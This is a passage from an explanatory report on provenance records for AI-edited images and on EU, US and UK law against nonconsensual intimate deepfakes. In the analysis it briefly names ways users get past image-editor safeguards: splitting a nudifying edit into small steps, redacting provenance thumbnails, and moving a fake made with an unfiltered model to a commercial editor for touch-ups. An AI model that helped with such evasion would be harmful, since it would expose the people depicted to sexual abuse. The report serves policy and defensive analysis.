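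If missing provenance were treated as suspicious, someone with an old phone, or someone editing a scan of a family photograph, would face more checks than the owner of a new Leica. Young and colleagues raise a similar concern that the public might come to distrust authentic pictures that lack provenance. The fairer policy is to use an image's history when there is one and treat a missing history as no evidence either way. This would catch careless users and those who don't know about the records, but it would do little against anyone who set out to remove them.

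### When the signer is wrong

A valid signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but the record can still be false. By design, C2PA does not rate a history as good or bad, and Young and colleagues stress that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. They warn that people can manipulate provenance signals to make real pictures look synthetic, or the reverse.

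The camera's record may be the weakest in the chain. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline device can't provide high-confidence provenance without secure hardware to protect signing. Every comparison with the source image depends on M₀, so a false M₀ would undermine the whole history even if the editing service signed M₁, M₂ and M₃ correctly. Since version 2.3, C2PA has responded by issuing certificates that reflect how secure the signing device is. A reviewer could then give less weight to a record from an insecure camera.

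*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short paper based on a longer technical study, calls C2PA promising but argues that nobody should rely on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. It warns that relying on it too early could mislead users, platforms and policymakers.

The objection is weaker when provenance is used to choose which edits to review. A court that accepts a false history may convict the wrong person, but an editing service that accepts one still runs the checks it would have run without metadata, as long as it never skips them because a picture's history looks clean. A false history of AI edits would put an innocent user through an extra review.

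Accurate records can also mislead. If a news photographer uses AI to remove dust from a picture of a real arrest, the record will correctly show an AI edit, but viewers may conclude that the arrest never happened. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers where the edits are and, when possible, thumbnails of the original. This works well when the edit is confined to a marked area, as with a speck of dust, but much less well when the editor redraws the whole picture.

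### When the history exposes someone

Provenance metadata that helps a reviewer can also harm the people in the picture. The camera manifest in C2PA's example includes where the photograph was taken. Someone who blurs a house number or covers a scar before posting a portrait might not realise that the file still contains a thumbnail of the original. If the service has also stored the editing instructions, they may describe exactly what that person wanted to hide.

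C2PA's main safeguard is that most of this information is optional. A later program can also redact an assertion from an earlier manifest by erasing its content and declaring the redaction in the new manifest. The program may cite the presence of personal information as the reason. Checking software can still verify the earlier manifest's signature, so one redaction doesn't break the chain.

But redaction can remove the evidence a reviewer needs most. A thumbnail of a woman in ordinary clothes could prove that someone undressed her in a later edit, and the user who made that edit could redact the thumbnail, citing her privacy. A service could treat a redacted source as missing and ask for the original. It could also keep the sensitive details in its own records and put only a reference in the file, but outside reviewers would then have to ask the service for access.

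Consent is a further difficulty because C2PA tells developers to get it from the person who wrote the instructions. In the cases that matter most for content policy, that person is altering a picture of someone else.

*TRACEMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark for tracing AI-edited images to the users who made them. This could help a victim find out who made a fake, but it could also expose a satirist or a dissident. By contrast, OpenAI tells developers not to infer a person or an account from its current tool's results. Logs are a compromise because they let the service connect an image to an account without putting the user's identity in every copy.

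Checking a picture also raises a privacy problem, because somebody has to upload it. OpenAI excludes its provenance checks from Zero Data Retention, an option for developers who don't want the company to store their data. A victim who wants to know where an intimate fake came from may therefore have to give it to another company.

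## What does the law require of services that edit images of real people?

Most laws on edited images apply either to the finished picture or to the tool that made it. The intermediate edits matter most under the European Union's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban doesn't mention edit chains, but companies are expected to guard against foreseeable ways around their safeguards, and editing in small steps is probably one of them. US federal law focuses on removing pictures after publication. The UK has rules on both removing pictures and the tools that make them.

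### What the EU ban forbids

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two practices to those forbidden by Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The first concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. The second concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

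A company may not put such a system on the EU market if the system's purpose is to make this material, as with a "nudification" app sold for undressing people in photographs. The ban also covers general image editors that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, if the company has not put "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in place.

The ban also covers deployers, the AI Act's term for those who use a system professionally, but only if they use it for the purpose of making this material. Someone who makes a fake of a classmate at home isn't a deployer, so national criminal law would normally apply instead.

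For adults, the ban covers only realistic pictures that reveal the genitals, pubic area, anus, buttocks or female breasts, or show sexually explicit activity, so it is narrower than the word "nudification" suggests. The table applies this definition to several nonconsensual edits of an adult's photograph.

| Edit | Within the ban? |
|---|---|
| Making a clothed person realistically nude | Yes |
| Putting a clothed person in a bikini | No, unless intimate parts are exposed |
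| Making an existing nude picture more explicit | Yes |
| Brightening an existing nude picture | No |
| Turning a portrait into a nude cartoon | Usually no, because it isn't realistic |
| Removing a headscarf | No |

The ban would therefore not cover many of the bikini pictures of women that Grok posted in January. It also would not cover the altered celebrity photographs or the election fakes, though other laws may apply to them.

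Consent has to cover "that generation or manipulation", so a service can't treat a person's consent to one nude edit of a portrait as permission for the later edits in the chain. Companies that offer systems meant for intimate pictures need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

### Which edit crosses the line

An edit to an intimate picture of an adult doesn't count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of a sexual activity. The regulation's examples are changing the background, adding a text heading and improving the contrast.

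This is a difference rule, but unlike the portrait service's limit on changes to a face, it counts any increase in exposure, however small, so a user can't avoid it by splitting the increase across ten edits.

A per-step check can also detect the decisive change, because one edit in the chain has to turn a picture without exposed intimate parts into one with them, and both pictures are available to the check. An accurate nudity detector would catch that edit without any record of the earlier ones. It is harder to tell whether the person is real and has consented.

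The exception is a bigger problem when a user moves between companies. Someone could make a fake nude with an unfiltered model, then upload it to a commercial editor and ask for better lighting. The lighting edit may make the fake more convincing, but it doesn't expose more of the body, so it appears to fall outside the ban. The editor's own policy may still forbid it.

A picture can count as realistic even if it doesn't fully match the person's actual appearance, so drift that slightly alters a nose or jaw doesn't exempt the picture. The person must still be identifiable, but the regulation sets no similarity score below which a drifting face stops counting as that person's.

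The rule on children is stricter, because the exception for edits that don't expose more of the body applies only to the ban on intimate images without consent. Brightening existing child sexual abuse material is therefore not exempt. National law may allow authorised work, including tests of whether an AI system complies with the ban.

### What counts as reasonable and adequate

The regulation's introductory text lists possible safeguards, including training a model to refuse, checking prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden result or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The company must account for known and foreseeable misuse, including ways around its safeguards that don't require significant technical modification.

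Editing in small steps seems to meet that description. It requires only ordinary use of the product, and Wang and colleagues published success rates for it in 2024, so a company would find it hard to argue in 2026 that it could not have foreseen the method.

This doesn't mean every company must run a trajectory check. Such checks would be hard to call the state of the art without published tests on image chains. A company could instead rely on a strong check of every output, which suits this ban well because exposed intimate parts are visible in the picture.

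The word "demonstrably" may be more demanding, because a company that has tested only single prompts has little evidence that its safeguards work against edit chains. A regulator could reasonably ask for test results on edit chains, though the regulation doesn't specify any test or maximum failure rate.

Companies also have to correct misuse that they observe or others report. If a researcher shows that a series of edits gets past an editor's safeguards, it isn't enough for the company to answer that the safeguards were adequate at launch. Which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the company released the system. A company that runs an editor on its own website can change the filter the same day, but the developer of an open model can't alter copies already on users' computers.

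The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on how the bans apply, with feedback open until 8 January 2027. They complement older, non-binding guidelines on the other prohibited practices. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* explains that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the prohibitions mean.

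### Fines and investigations

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million. A start-up that earns €2 million a year from an undressing app could be fined at most €140,000, so losing access to the market may be the more serious penalty for it.

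National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. This probably includes the image editors in ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The office can demand access to a system and order a company to keep data needed for an investigation. Such an order could preserve logs of an edit chain that the company would normally delete.

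It is too early to say how well this arrangement works. In June, a national communications regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not yet fully defined the practical details, including how national authorities and the AI Office would divide the work (Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*). People can now complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

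On the day the ban began, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. That law can apply to Grok as part of X, but Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* notes that it doesn't cover standalone nudification apps. The AI Act ban can fill some of this gap.

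### The argument over the ban

The main argument for regulating tools is that removing images comes too late. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, said that victims previously had to seek a remedy after finding a picture, and that the ban stops the harm at its source (Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this view. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to sexual deepfakes, including 46 women, or about one in six of the female members. But only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual pictures that were still online. Another 22 had pages that put a link to an undressing app beside their biography or portrait. Others appeared only in search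 results for pages that may no longer exist or may never have existed.

The European Union accepts in the regulation that the ban also restricts expression and business. It defends the restriction as proportionate because the rule on adults covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people, excludes consensual images, and requires only reasonable safeguards from makers of general tools. Non-realistic artistic nudes and medical uses with consent remain lawful.

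Those limits protect a good deal of legitimate work, but the vague standard for safeguards could still discourage some of it. A company facing a fine of 7% of turnover may refuse a lawful swimwear edit rather than argue later about whether its filter was adequate. A precise numerical limit would be easier to follow, but companies might then do only enough to meet it.

Shultz and colleagues, by contrast, worry that enforcement will be too weak. They want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open models, and they point out that much of the harm comes from small sites, often outside the EU. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports a final vote of 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions, but this doesn't show how much support the ban itself had, because the vote covered a package that also delayed other AI rules.

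### Does the EU require an edit history?

A separate rule, Article 50(2) of the AI Act, requires companies to mark AI-generated or AI-manipulated output in a form that software can read. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, again whichever is higher for large companies.

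Article 50(2) requires companies to mark output so that it can be detected as artificial or manipulated, using a method that is effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. It doesn't require the fuller edit history that C2PA records can hold, so a watermark that shows only that AI was involved could be enough.

The duty also has an exception that is hard to apply to edit chains. A company doesn't have to mark output when its system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the input. Suppose a photographer makes thirty adjustments to a portrait, none of them substantial, and the last version looks quite different from the first. None of the thirty outputs needs a mark if "input" means the picture supplied for each edit, but the later ones do if it means the original portrait.

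The second reading makes more sense within one conversation, where the photographer supplied only the original and the model made every later picture. It is harder to apply when the photographer uploads each result to a new conversation, because the photographer has then supplied the latest file as the input. A service can avoid the question by marking every output, as OpenAI does with its images.

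Deployers must also inform people who are exposed to deepfakes, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. That duty would not have helped the woman in Julien Odoul's picture, because his caption already disclosed the use of AI.

### The Take It Down Act and Minnesota's law

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures without consent. It covers both real pictures and "digital forgeries", which are intimate pictures of an identifiable person, made or altered with technology, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones.

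This test concerns the finished picture, so a forgery made in one request has the same legal status as an identical one made in twelve edits. Image drift could matter in borderline cases, because heavy speckle or a distorted hand might reveal that a picture is fake and so put it outside the definition. As editors cause less drift, fewer pictures will fall outside the definition for that reason.

Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. If a later edit crops the picture or changes its background, the result is no longer an identical copy, and the victim may have to find it and send another request.

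The removal duty doesn't require an image editor to prevent the picture from being made. An editor that returns pictures privately to each user isn't mainly a host for users' content, so the duty would usually begin only when the picture reached a site like X.

Victims benefit from a fixed deadline that applies whatever a platform's own rules are. Digital-rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object that the deadline encourages platforms to remove lawful pictures without checking. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith, but gives the person who posted it no formal right to contest the removal. Someone could therefore misuse a removal request to suppress journalism or satire.

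Shultz and colleagues contrast the American deadline with EU law, which sets no fixed time for removal. Neither a ban on tools nor a removal deadline replaces the other, because a ban leaves existing fakes online and a deadline still allows 48 hours of sharing.

A Minnesota law targets nudification tools themselves and has drawn a court challenge. Any such American law must comply with the First Amendment's protection of speech. A rule limited to apps sold for undressing people restricts little lawful expression, but a seller could evade it by relabeling the app as a general photo editor. Covering every editor capable of producing a nude would prevent that, but it would put more lawful art, fashion and medical work at risk.

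### Rules in the United Kingdom

The UK now also requires platforms to remove AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours, according to Shultz and colleagues. It goes further than US federal law by creating offences that cover the tools that generate such images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, gives police non-statutory guidance on these offences.

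Some pictures that the EU ban leaves out can count as intimate under British law. The Sexual Offences Act 2003, as it applies in England and Wales, counts a person as being in an intimate state if only underwear covers their genitals, buttocks or breasts. This broader definition protects more people from sexualised edits, but it makes automated checks harder because underwear is common in lawful advertising and the picture alone doesn't show who consented.

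In January 2026, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X over the Grok pictures under the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful online content. Ofcom is investigating whether X met its duties to assess the risk of illegal content and protect people in the UK from it. Those duties apply to the platform's systems as a whole, so X could have breached them whether a user made a picture with one request or several. Ofcom would not need to reconstruct an edit chain to find a breach.
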